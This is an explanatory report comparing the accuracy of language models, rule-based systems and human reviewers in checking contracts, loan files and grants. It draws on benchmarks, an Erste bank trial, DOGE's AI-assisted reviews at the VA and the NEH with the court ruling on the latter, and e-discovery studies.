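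*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models that were new in mid-2025 on similar questions. Each model received the whole contract and had to copy out the relevant sentences or reply "no related clause". The researchers counted wrong "no related clause" replies separately and called them "laziness". GPT-4.1 gave that reply for 7.1 percent of the questions where a clause existed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 1.1 percent.

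Gemini looks far safer on this measure. But Liu and colleagues also published F1 scores and the F2 variant, which gives recall more weight. Together these determine recall and precision. The last two columns below are estimates, based on recall and precision, of how often each model returned a clause that was not there.

| Model | "No related clause" when there was one | Recall | Clause returned when there was none |
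|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B (compressed) | 30.6% | 35% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | 69% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 62% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | 71% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 31% | 85% |

The models that rarely marked a clause as absent by mistake were the same ones that often returned an irrelevant clause. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, never wrongly marked a clause as absent because it nearly always returned something. GPT-4.1 mini had the best F1 score in the study, at only 0.644.

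The recall column also depends on a strict rule that counted an extract only if it contained the entire labelled passage, so most of GPT-4.1's misses were incomplete quotations. Tekin accepted an extract that shared half its distinct words with the label. The old RoBERTa model's recall of 82 percent therefore doesn't show that it reads contracts better than GPT-4.1, which scored 69 percent.

For a buyer checking that a required clause is present, a false denial does far more harm than a partial quotation. Suppose 900 of 1,000 agreements contain the clause. At GPT-4.1's rates, the tool would wrongly report it missing from 64 agreements and correctly report it missing from about 80 of the other 100. About 44 percent of its reports of a missing clause would therefore be wrong, even with every page supplied. That is much better than the four in five wrong when a flawless reader saw only the first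 170 of 300 pages, and current models would probably do better. But 44 percent is far too high for sending termination notices unread.

Figures for a single kind of clause need particular care because they often rest on few contracts. Tekin gives an upper limit of 16.8 percent for false reports of governing-law clauses, even though there were none on 19 contracts. The formula for this limit reduces to 3.84/(*n* + 3.84) when there are no errors in *n* cases, so getting it down to 1 percent would take about 380 cases without an error. Only nine of CUAD's 41 kinds of clause had at least 30 test contracts with the clause and at least 30 without. If a brochure lists accuracy for each kind of clause from a test of this size, the figures are mostly noise.

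### The same score with different verdicts

Compliance questions are usually about what a contract establishes, which is harder to determine than where a clause appears. The ContractNLI test set pairs each of 123 non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) with 17 statements, for example that the recipient may copy confidential information. For each statement, the correct answer is that the agreement supports it, contradicts it or does not mention it.

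In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the full agreements. Accuracy ranged from 74.2 percent for Qwen-3.5-4B to 83.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-6 Astra at 81.8 percent. The best model was wrong on about one judgement in six. Some of these errors may come from disputable labels, since the researchers scored against the existing annotations without rechecking them.

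They then asked about the same statement alone, with the other 16 statements visible, and as one of 17 answers in varying order. The contract and the correct answer stayed the same. In 22 of 30 comparisons, some of a model's answers went from wrong to right while others went from right to wrong. Qwen-3.5-9B changed 15 of 90 answers when the other statements became visible, but gained only one correct answer overall. A supplier whose agreement was among the 15 could pass or fail depending on what else was on the checklist, even though the tool's accuracy would hardly change.

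Averages also don't show which mistakes a model makes. On a further 93 agreements, Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84.9 percent of the time when the agreement did not mention the subject. Jev, a very cheap model that picks from fixed answers, was right 59.5 percent of the time. On contradictions, Jev was right 92.3 percent of the time and Sonnet 66.0 percent, though there were only 13 of them. A firm worried about missing a breach might reasonably prefer Jev despite its lower overall score.

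An answer of "not mentioned" claims that something is absent from the document, and smaller models often get this wrong even when given the full text. In *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026), a study of open models on the same test set, Google's Gemma-4 E4B wrongly found support or contradiction in about 390 of the 903 cases where the correct answer was "not mentioned". For most of the models, the probability assigned to an answer did not reliably indicate whether it was right, which matters for any system that sends only doubtful cases to a person.

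Asking a model the same question again does little to improve accuracy. Zhang and colleagues put each question to four models twelve times. On the 93 further agreements, when a model gave the same answer every time, that answer was right 80 percent of the time for Jev and 92 percent for Sonnet. Taking the majority of three answers changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point, and sometimes lowered it. In the original ten-model test, GPT-6 Astra gave the same wrong answer all twelve times on six of 30 questions.

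Rules that depend on several clauses add another source of error, though training may reduce it. Training on such cases raised the accuracy of Singh and colleagues' small models by 22 to 43 points. But GPT-4o wrote the scenarios and another model checked the labels, so some of the gain may come from learning patterns in GPT-4o's scenarios. The researchers cite earlier work in which models scored 92.6 percent on generated privacy cases and 80.3 percent on real ones.

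### Separating the evidence from the rule

The strongest results for automation come from giving the model less to decide. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes a system built at Fujitsu that uses the model to establish facts and ordinary logic software to apply the policy.

One rule in PolicyGuard prohibits an NDA from allowing more than ten days to confirm an oral disclosure in writing. Before any review, PolicyGuard turns the rule into a formula and three yes/no questions: whether the agreement covers oral disclosures, whether it requires written confirmation, and whether the deadline is ten days or less. If a clause allows 30 days, the model answers yes, yes and no, and supplies the supporting text. The logic software then reports non-compliance. A reviewer who disagrees can see whether the model misread the clause or the company wrote the wrong rule.

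The researchers tested 95 company guidelines on five NDAs, and the company's legal team verified all 475 answers. Every method in this table used GPT-4.1.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 on non-compliant cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "compliant" | 86.5% | Not applicable |
| Direct prompt with the full guideline and contract | 75.8% | 42.2% |
| PolicyGuard | 93.4% | 73.7% |

Direct prompting was less accurate than approving every case would have been, because it flagged so many compliant cases. PolicyGuard was clearly more accurate than both, but it still made about 31 wrong decisions, which is a lot when only about 64 of the 475 cases were non-compliant.

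PolicyGuard was also far more consistent. Over ten runs, 97 percent of its decisions stayed the same. It got 92.1 percent of cases right every time, compared with 69.1 percent for the direct prompt. A supplier who asks for a second review should get the same answer, and PolicyGuard comes close to meeting that standard.

About half of the improvement in accuracy didn't require the logic software. When the researchers gave the prompted model a tightened version of each rule alongside the original guideline, its accuracy rose from 76.1 to 84.4 percent. Vague policies apparently caused many of the errors, and a company can prevent those errors by rewriting its policies.

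*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a rule engine over three frontier models on LegalBench tasks. The engine correctly judged whether evidence was hearsay in 45 of 47 cases, while the models got between 35 and 40 right. The engine's lead over GPT-5.4 on that task could be due to chance, but across all 949 test cases it was significantly more accurate than each model.

The PolicyGuard researchers tested their own system on five contracts of one type, so its lead over prompting is better established than the 93.4 percent figure. The system can also miss violations, because it searches for the clauses relevant to each rule and shows the model only those. If the search misses a forbidden clause, the model answers "no", and the logic step cannot correct that answer, so the formula is not satisfied and the system reports compliance.

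Vendors' comparisons are weaker evidence. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026* (2026) reports that general-purpose AI makes mistakes on the provisions that carry the most risk, but LegalOn sells contract review software and compared its own product with 11 AI models. Its 3,282 head-to-head reviews can rank the products but don't show how often each one makes mistakes. A buyer could draw on the 21 guidelines it tested to plan a trial on their own contracts.

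### A bank checks 11 loan applications

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes such a trial on real files, carried out during an internship at the Austrian bank Erste. Claude Opus 4.8 first turned the bank's corporate lending policy, 50 pages in 90 numbered paragraphs, into separate rules. In each of five runs, it extracted 34 to 36 rules, including all 16 that an expert considered critical. Voboril kept the 36 rules that appeared in at least three runs.

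The model then checked each rule against the full text of each of 11 applications, one at a time, for a total of 396 checks.

| Verdict | Meaning | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | The application meets the rule, or the rule does not apply | 290 |
| Policy exception | A defined departure from policy that staff must document | 41 |
| Non-compliant | The rule applies and the application does not meet it | 38 |
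| Missing information | The tool lacks information it needs to decide | 25 |
| Manual review required | The rule needs human judgement | 2 |

The tool marked 11 of the 13 policy exceptions the bank already knew of in these applications. In one of the other two cases, it recognised the exception but answered "compliant" because the application already disclosed it. That looks more like the result of an unclear instruction than a misreading. The other case concerned covenants, which are promises by the borrower, such as keeping a financial ratio above some level. The application ended with a list of covenants from an earlier loan, and the tool could not determine whether they applied to the new one. It did not answer "manual review required", the verdict available for such doubts.

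The tool's recall was 85 percent (11 of 13), but with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 58 to 96 percent. The 13 were also just the exceptions that people had found. The tool found others that staff had overlooked, including missing collateral. This is the best argument for using it, but it also means nobody knows the true number of exceptions or the tool's real recall.

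Precision is also unknown, because classifying every finding would have taken too much expert time. The tool returned something other than "compliant" about ten times per application, often flagging one issue under several rules. Voboril and an expert examined selected findings in detail, confirmed several and rejected others, and concluded that the tool tends to flag too much.

That tendency is tolerable if people check the flags. The 290 "compliant" verdicts are a bigger worry for a bank that wants to automate. If the bank accepted them unread, nearly three quarters of the checks would become final, and the trial offers little evidence about how many were wrong beyond the 13 known exceptions. Voboril recommends the tool as support for reviewers, and the evidence doesn't justify relying on it further.

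### "Missing information" as a verdict

The 25 "missing information" verdicts came mainly from rules that refer to other documents, which the tool could not open. A tool limited to "compliant" and "non-compliant" would have had to guess, whereas staff can see from a "missing information" verdict what they need to fetch.

The "missing information" verdict also complicates comparisons of error rates. Suppose a tool makes 100 checks, gets 80 right and 10 wrong, and returns "missing information" for 10. Its accuracy is 80 percent if those 10 count as errors, 89 percent if they are left out and 90 percent if they count as correct. A tool can also lower its error rate by returning "missing information" for every difficult rule. Buyers therefore need both the error rate among definite verdicts and the share of checks that ended without one. In the Erste trial, 6.3 percent of checks ended in "missing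 information".

Models are not good at noticing missing facts unprompted. In the Query Sufficiency test, which omits details such as the jurisdiction from a legal question, the 12 models that Chen and colleagues tested scored between 47 and 59 percent. The loan tool's task was easier because each rule specifies the information required to apply it.

Even so, the tool gave a doubtful verdict when a document was missing from its input. One rule required an analysis of the risks in the borrower's industry. The tool found no such analysis and answered "non-compliant". Voboril counts this as accurate, because the files supplied did not include everything needed to satisfy the rule. The verdict is correct about those files, but it does not show whether the loan complied, because the analysis may have been in another of the bank's files.

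"Missing information" seems the better answer by the trial's own definitions. It leads someone to look for the analysis, while "non-compliant" implies that the account manager never obtained it. If a "non-compliant" verdict blocked loans automatically, a company could lose its credit because somebody had uploaded an incomplete folder. A more capable model might still have made the same error, which was to treat the folder as complete.

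Another finding from the trial is better supported. Companies below a certain turnover need a short environmental and social risk assessment called an ESG Factor Heatmap. The tool read the borrower's turnover, determined that the heatmap was required, and found the application's ESG section blank. It could check the section where the answer belonged, which it could not do for the industry analysis.

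The bank could build this distinction into the tool by giving it a list of the documents in a complete application, marked to show which have arrived. If an analysis was absent, the tool could then answer "non-compliant" only when every document on the list had arrived, and "missing information" otherwise. Min and colleagues proposed this rule for choosing between "no" and "unknown". Someone at the bank would have to draw up the list and keep it accurate.

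## Two government reviews that relied on partial text

A wrong verdict in the Erste trial took up some of an expert's time, but in the spring of 2025, two US federal agencies cancelled contracts and grants after reviews in which a language model had received only a small part of the material. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that President Trump created in January 2025, handled the AI step in both cases. Outsiders later obtained the prompts and many of the results, which show how each review worked but not always which errors came from the missing text.

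### The first 10,000 characters

An executive order of February 2025 gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals for veterans, had 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of government or health care, joined DOGE on 17 March and wrote the first version of a review tool the next day, using AI to help with the code. The US news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and the contracts it flagged, interviewed Lavingia, and asked half a dozen experts in AI and procurement to assess the tool.

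The tool sent each contract to a language model twice. The first pass extracted details such as the contract number and total value. The second classified the contract as "munchable" or not, "munchable" being Lavingia's word for one the department could cancel. The main test was whether the work directly supported patient care.

Both passes received only the first 10,000 characters of the document. ProPublica puts that at about 2,500 words, although in ordinary English prose it would be around 1,700. For the 300-page supplier agreement in the earlier example, the model would have received about the first four or five pages. Because the second pass used the same excerpt as the first, it could not recover anything the cut had removed.

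The effect of cutting the text depended on how the instructions framed the question. A contract passed the patient-care test only if the text showed a connection to care, so missing text made a flag more likely. The model also had to flag contracts for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) work, and missing text probably made those flags less likely. It flagged very few contracts for DEI work, and procurement experts told ProPublica that such information was very unlikely to appear in the first few pages.

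### A verdict based on "not found"

For one contract, the first pass returned "not found" in every field, but the second pass still marked it munchable. The stated reason was a lack of evidence of essential medical procedures or direct clinical support, along with an assumption that the contract covered administrative work. In fact, the contract paid for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to reposition patients, at VA medical centres, including three sites in Maryland. The contract described the lifts as critical safety devices.

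Min and colleagues tested whether models make this error, answering "no" where the evidence supports only "unknown". In this case, a simple software rule could have prevented it by sending any contract with no extracted details to a person before the second pass. The reason the fields were empty is less clear. The cut may have removed the description of the work, but a contract number normally appears on the first page, so the conversion of the file to text may have failed too.

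The tool also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, a total of some $37 billion, although some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica found that wrong values occurred sometimes because the model had an outdated version of the contract and sometimes because it picked an irrelevant number from the page. The $34 million figure recurred so often that it may well have come from standard wording on a form, which the complete contract would also have contained. Public databases such as USASpending already listed the correct values, so the department did not need a language model for this step.

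Other mistakes came from the rules. The model flagged internet service for VA offices because it was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". That describes the contract correctly, but hospitals need the internet. The prompt also listed tasks that VA staff could supposedly take over easily, and the model flagged more than 500 contracts for that reason. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies government use of AI, said that such a judgement requires a sophisticated understanding of medical care, management and available staff. The prompt's corrections for earlier mistakes all dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, not with contracts it had flagged wrongly.

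The last column of this table is a judgement based on ProPublica's account, not a test result.

| Result | Likely cause | Would the full text have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling-lift maintenance flagged | No details extracted, and an assumption in their place | Probably, if the model had received it |
| About 1,100 contracts valued at $34 million | Wrong number on the page, or an outdated contract | Not reliably |
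| Internet service flagged | A rule that favoured only direct patient care | No |
| Few contracts flagged for DEI | Relevant wording not in the opening pages | Yes, by producing more flags |

### From flag to cancellation

Lavingia accepted that the tool made mistakes and blamed a lack of time and proper equipment. He said he had to use an older model because the VA already had a contract for it. The cut puzzled the experts, since OpenAI's models accepted inputs more than 50 times as long. An older model might explain why each input was short, but not why the tool never used the rest of the contract. The software could have sent the remaining text in further pieces, as in the scanning method that Khan and T tested.

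Lavingia also said that nobody could review so many contracts by hand in 30 days. That depends on how thorough the review has to be. At an hour per contract, 76,000 contracts would occupy about 475 people full time for a month. The VA has nearly 500,000 employees, but most work in hospitals and clinics. Using a tool to choose which contracts people should read first would have been a reasonable response to the deadline, and Lavingia describes his tool in roughly those terms. He gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top, expected others to vet it, and said that no contract ended "without human review". He added that he would never recommend that someone run his code and act on its output.

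The number of flags is therefore a poor guide to the number of cancellations.

| Group | Contracts |
|---|---|
| Under review by the VA | 76,000 |
| Flagged by the tool | More than 2,000 |
| Cancelled by the VA, whether flagged or not | Nearly 600 |
| Flagged, and confirmed by ProPublica as cancelled | At least two dozen |

On these figures from June 2025, the VA had cancelled at least 1 percent and at most about 30 percent of the flagged contracts. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the reporters confirmed cancellations by checking public contracting websites and then looking for people who knew what each contract did. The confirmed cases include a contract to maintain a gene sequencing device used in cancer research and another to analyze blood samples for a VA study. ProPublica lists the ceiling-lift contract only as flagged. Even the confirmed cancellations may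 not have resulted from the flags, because staff could have chosen the same contracts for other reasons.

The VA said that its contracting experts and senior staff review each decision several times, and that it makes contingency plans before cancelling services it cannot provide itself. If so, the flags were advisory. Some employees described a less careful process to ProPublica, saying that they could not see who made the final decisions and sometimes had only hours to defend a contract. An internal email limited each defence to 255 characters. However, the email and the short deadlines predate Lavingia's arrival, so they are only indirect evidence of how staff handled his list.

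Outsiders have had difficulty checking the VA's decisions. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and their consequences for veterans, and ProPublica reported that the VA had declined lawmakers' requests for details. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told ProPublica that, given the VA's silence, there was no reason to be confident that anyone had done the necessary checks. Neither the senators' request nor Amey's doubts show that the tool caused a wrongful cancellation.

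### A yes-or-no question about 1,162 grants

The second review is much better documented. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholarship, archives and museums. In early April 2025, DOGE staff terminated more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and grant holders sued. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Colleen McMahon, the federal judge in New York who decided the case on 7 May 2026, reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. Further figures come from the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026). The plaintiffs chose which facts to include, but cite testimony or documents for them.

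NEH staff had already rated every grant since January 2021 for how far it promoted DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology", which executive orders had told agencies to stop funding. They marked a grant "N/A" if they saw no risk that it promoted any of these. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders on 12 March and received the ratings the next day. Neither had previously worked in government or reviewed humanities projects. By then, Fox had searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

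Fox then turned to the 1,162 grants that staff had marked "N/A". For each one, he gave ChatGPT the short description from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt required a yes or no and an explanation, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI or check how ChatGPT understood the term. He copied the explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" in the spreadsheets that he and Cavanaugh used to choose grants for termination.

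Neither man read the applications. Cavanaugh testified that they looked at the description, the size of the grant and the money still unpaid, and did not consult project websites or other sources. He considered the description thorough. ChatGPT received each description in full, but nobody supplied the documents that contained the missing material, including the application and the peer reviewers' assessments.

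Michael McDonald, the acting chairman of the NEH, did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare any grant whose rationale showed no DEI component, but acknowledged that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Fox sent the termination notices from an address outside the agency's email system, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. The notice that McMahon reproduces refers to the agency's priorities and the President's agenda but does not mention DEI or ChatGPT, so a recipient could not have challenged ChatGPT's rationale.

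Some grant holders had planned their work around the money. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor with a $60,000 grant for a book on the antiquities trade, alleged that the NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her job. Lee Jasperse lost an entire fellowship because it depended on $30,000 from the agency.

### Would the applications have helped?

Many of ChatGPT's answers look wrong even from the descriptions alone. It said yes to an edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome, on the grounds that the project would contribute to understanding Roman history and law. It also said yes to the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and the preservation of Boston Pops concert recordings. When lawyers showed McDonald ChatGPT's rationale for its answer on a grant to digitise antique books with movable flaps, he said that it mischaracterised the grant, which he could tell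 without the application.

The full applications would have helped answer questions that the descriptions could not, such as whether a project had scholarly merit. But they could easily have produced more yes answers, because Fox asked whether a project related "at all" to DEI, and a longer text contains more passages that might.

The missing definition also makes it impossible to calculate an error rate. Fox testified that any grant about a particular minority group counted as DEI, a much broader definition than McDonald's. ChatGPT applied an unstated standard, answering yes for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans and no for a project for veterans in West Texas. McMahon thought ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that its users wanted reasons to cancel, but nobody tested this.

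### How many grants ChatGPT flagged

Accounts of the case often misstate the numbers. For example, devtake's *A judge killed DOGE's grant purge* reports that 1,057 of 1,163 grants, or 97 percent, were flagged as DEI. Those figures actually work out to 91 percent, but that is not ChatGPT's flag rate either.

The total of 1,163 appears to be a row number, since the descriptions in Fox's spreadsheet run from row 2 to row 1,163, which makes 1,162 grants. The 1,057 is a bigger problem because it mixes results from two sources. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, Fox combined the grants for which ChatGPT answered yes with those that NEH staff had already rated as a risk, and counted them all as DEI. The 97 percent may come from a separate comparison, since DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40.

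As a rough estimate, ChatGPT answered yes for about 760 of the 1,162 grants, or two thirds. This assumes that it answered no for the roughly 400 grants with no DEI flag from either staff or ChatGPT, and yes for the rest. The other 300 or so of the 1,057 would then come from the staff ratings.

That is still a high rate for grants that staff had considered harmless. But staff assessed whether a grant promoted DEI, while ChatGPT assessed whether it related to DEI at all, so their disagreement is weak evidence about which was more accurate.

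Grants that ChatGPT did not flag as DEI had little protection. DOGE presumed that these 400 or so grants were wasteful unless they fitted the administration's priorities, and it allowed no exceptions for flagged grants. If the 40 or so grants that survived were all unflagged, about 90 percent of the unflagged grants still lost their funding. At that rate, if ChatGPT had not flagged any of the 760 grants it did flag, only about 76 of them would have survived. More accurate reading by the model would therefore have made little difference, because the process was designed to cancel nearly every grant.

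### What the court decided

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. She compared the argument to a lawyer blaming AI for invented case citations. Fox had described ChatGPT's answers as an intermediary step, but neither he nor the government could name a grant that he had kept after disagreeing with a "yes", so a "yes" was binding in practice.

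McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds:

- **First Amendment.** DOGE chose grants because it associated them with DEI viewpoints or with the Biden administration. The government may not withdraw funding from private speech for such reasons.
- **Equal protection, under the Fifth Amendment.** DOGE used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation as criteria for termination.
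- **Lack of authority.** Congress gave DOGE no power over NEH grants, and DOGE made the decisions in place of the agency's chairman.

She did not rule that deciding from partial text is unlawful. A review that applied the same criteria after reading every application in full would have had the same three defects. On the First Amendment claim, she wrote that the coherence of the classifications did not matter, because DOGE had set out to remove grants it associated with disfavoured ideas.

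The plaintiffs also argued that ending grants in bulk, without considering each one, was arbitrary and capricious under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. This claim was much closer to the problem of unread text, but McMahon did not decide it. Recent Supreme Court orders had made it uncertain whether her court could hear the claim, and winning on it would not have added to the plaintiffs' remedy.

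The failure to read the applications still counted as evidence against the government's claim that the terminations rewarded merit and reduced waste. McMahon said that nothing supported this claim, because DOGE had not reviewed the applications or compared the merits of any projects.

Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that the judge permanently blocked the government from enforcing the terminations. Her declaration, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge ruled DOGE grant cuts violated First and Fifth Amendments*, also means the terminations have no legal effect. Grant holders who want a court to order payment may have to sue separately in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government.

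The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit could reverse her ruling, and jurisdiction is probably the part most vulnerable to challenge. In emergency orders in two earlier disputes over cancelled grants, the Supreme Court at least partly sided with the government on jurisdiction. McMahon distinguished those cases because the claims she decided rested on the Constitution and on limits to DOGE's authority, not on the grant agreements. A reversal on jurisdiction would not mean that her account of the review was wrong.

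### The limits of case evidence

These two reviews became public because something had gone wrong. A source gave ProPublica the VA code. In the NEH lawsuit, the government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record, with nothing about ChatGPT, and produced about 3,700 more after the judge ordered it to supplement them. An agency that used a similar tool carefully would be much less likely to face a leak or a lawsuit, so these cases can't show how often automated review fails in government, or whether it fails more often than staff working to the same deadline.

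These cases also do not yield reliable error rates for the two tools, because ProPublica and McMahon picked examples that illustrated particular faults, as journalists and judges normally do. To measure the VA tool's precision, someone would have to draw flagged contracts at random, read them in full and judge them against a clear rule. A sample of 300 would give the share of wrong flags to within about six percentage points. Measuring recall would require a second sample from the contracts the tool did not flag.

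Cases are better evidence of what can happen. One ceiling-lift contract shows that a tool in government use recommended a cancellation after extracting no information. The NEH record shows that an agency head can put his name to terminations without knowing that a chatbot supplied the reasons. Experiments on truncation can measure how much accuracy falls when text is cut, but they can't show who would act on the answer or what a grant holder would lose.

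Besides leaving text unread, both reviews used vague rules and were under political pressure to cancel. Lavingia published a version of his script, so researchers with access to the contracts could separate some of these causes by running the original prompt on the first 10,000 characters and on the full text, then doing the same with a prompt that defined its terms and allowed "unknown" as an answer. If full text alone removed few of the wrong flags, the rules would be the main cause. The experiment could not measure the effect of the political aim, which influenced both the wording of the prompt and what officials did with the flags.

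## How accurate human reviewers are and whether they catch a machine's errors

Both government reviews had a human step between the model's answers and the cancellations, and the VA defended its decisions by saying that experienced staff had checked them. That defence depends on the assumption that people read more accurately than software, or at least notice its mistakes. Supporters of automation dispute this assumption, and research on litigation, some of it forty years old, solidly supports them.

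### Lawyers who believed they had found 75 percent

In American lawsuits, each side must hand over documents that are relevant to the other side's requests, a process called discovery, so lawyers need to know how much of the relevant material a search has found. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested this on just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, that a company's lawyers were using to defend a large lawsuit. Two of the lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and paralegals who knew the case turned them into keyword searches. The lawyers read the results and asked for more searches until they stated in writing that they were satisfied, meaning they believed they had more than 75 percent of the relevant documents.

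The researchers then took random samples from the parts of the collection most likely to contain missed documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that they came from outside the search results. Recall averaged 20 percent across the 40 requests measured. This is an upper estimate because the samples did not cover the whole collection.

Average precision was 79 percent, which may explain the lawyers' confidence. Most of the documents they saw were relevant, and they never saw the ones the searches missed. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, recount that the case concerned a train that failed to stop at the end of the line. One side called this "the unfortunate incident" in its documents, while the other wrote of an accident or a disaster, and the searchers could not anticipate every phrase.

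These were retrieval misses, since nobody had opened the missing documents. Modern search tools also compare meaning, so the 20 percent figure is weak evidence of how they perform. The overestimate remains more relevant. Suppose a firm searches for a forbidden clause that one agreement in five contains. If it believes its recall is 75 percent, it will calculate a risk of 5.9 percent after a clean result, using the remaining-risk formula. If its recall is actually 20 percent, the risk is 16.7 percent.

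### When people read every document

Reading every document avoids retrieval misses but doesn't produce consistent answers. Roitblat and colleagues studied Verizon's review of documents requested by the US Department of Justice about its purchase of MCI, another telephone company. For about four months, 225 attorneys worked on 1.6 million items, at a cost of $13.6 million. About two years later, two five-person teams of experienced reviewers each reread the same random sample of 5,000 documents.

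| Review | Documents marked relevant, out of 5,000 |
|---|---|
| Original attorneys | 488 |
| Team A | 1,209 |
| Team B | 1,438 |
| Both Team A and Team B | 580 |

Between them, the new teams marked 2,067 documents as relevant, but they agreed on only 28 percent of those. Oot, a senior Verizon lawyer who co-wrote the study, then decided which team was right wherever they disagreed. This left 955 relevant documents. The original attorneys had marked only 216 of them, or 23 percent.

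That figure treats the later reading as correct, which is debatable. A request for everything relevant to a merger is also much vaguer than a question about whether a contract requires insurance, so some of the disagreement reflects judgement. But such disagreement is common. Barnett and Godjevac (2011) compared seven groups of reviewers and found that all seven agreed on only 43 percent of document families, judging 34 percent irrelevant and 9 percent relevant.

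Roitblat and colleagues also had two companies classify the Verizon documents by computer. Both systems agreed with the original attorneys on about 83 percent of 1.8 million documents, while the new human teams agreed with those attorneys on 76 and 72 percent of the sample. The researchers concluded that the systems were no less accurate than a team of reviewers. But a program that marked no documents as relevant would have agreed with the original attorneys about 91 percent of the time, because they had marked so few.

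Measured against the attorneys' original decisions, the human reviewers and the computer systems had similar recall, between 46 and 53 percent. The systems had higher precision, at 27 and 30 percent, compared with 20 and 18 percent for the human reviewers. The systems therefore reproduced the original decisions at least as well as people did, but those decisions were themselves unreliable.

### Computer-assisted review compared with reading everything

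*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) used a better standard of comparison. It drew on results from the 2009 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a research event hosted by a US government agency. The organisers wrote mock discovery requests for 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the collapsed energy company.

A team from the search company H5 and another from the University of Waterloo answered five of the requests. They combined searches, machine learning and human judgement, and read between 0.5 and 4.1 percent of the collection. For comparison, law students or professional reviewers read a sample for each request, and Grossman and Cormack estimated how well these readers would have done on the full collection. A senior lawyer ruled on the decisions that participating teams disputed.

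| Subject of request | Manual reviewers | Assisted recall | Manual recall | Assisted precision | Manual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prepay" transactions | Law students | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Transactions under an accounting rule | Law students | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | Professionals | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
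| Football and gambling | Professionals | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Average | | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The assisted teams' lead in average precision was far larger than chance would explain. Their lead in average recall was not statistically significant, although their leads in recall on forecasts and on document destruction were.

To check whether the missed documents were borderline, Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had rejected in two of the requests. They classed 65 percent as plain mistakes and 31 percent as misreadings of the instructions, leaving 4 percent open to argument. For a request about shredding, one reviewer had rejected an email in which the writer said "I'll be shredding" until 11 a.m. Grossman and Cormack list fatigue, inattention and overlooking part of the document as possible reasons for the errors. Human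 reviewers can therefore skip text too, and they don't log which lines they read.

The comparison shows what good computer-assisted review could achieve in 2009, but not what was typical. It covers two of the eleven participating teams, chosen because they seemed most likely to beat manual review, and Cormack had worked on the Waterloo team's system. Both teams' results also depended on people. At Waterloo, a person looked at every document the team handed over. The study is strong evidence against treating a full manual reading as the gold standard, but it doesn't show that software can decide alone.

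### Lawyers and language models on contracts

The best-known early comparison of lawyers and language models on contracts is *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024), by Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues at Onit, which sells legal software. They asked junior lawyers, outsourced reviewers and several language models to check ten procurement contracts against a list of standards, and they treated the majority view of senior lawyers as the correct answer. The table includes a version of GPT-4, which had the best overall score of the models at judging whether a contract met each standard.

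| | Junior lawyers | Outsourced reviewers | GPT-4-1106 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision in judging issues | 87.6% | 93.3% | 83.5% |
| Recall in judging issues | 84.5% | 82.3% | 91.0% |
| Recall in locating the relevant text | 54.2% | 66.6% | 57.5% |
| Minutes per contract | 56 | 201 | 4.7 |
| Cost per contract | $74.26 | $36.85 | $0.25 |

All three scored 86 or 87 percent on F1. The model found more of the issues than the people did, but it also raised more false ones. All three were much worse at locating the relevant text than at reaching the right verdict, so they may reach the correct verdict but cite the wrong clause.

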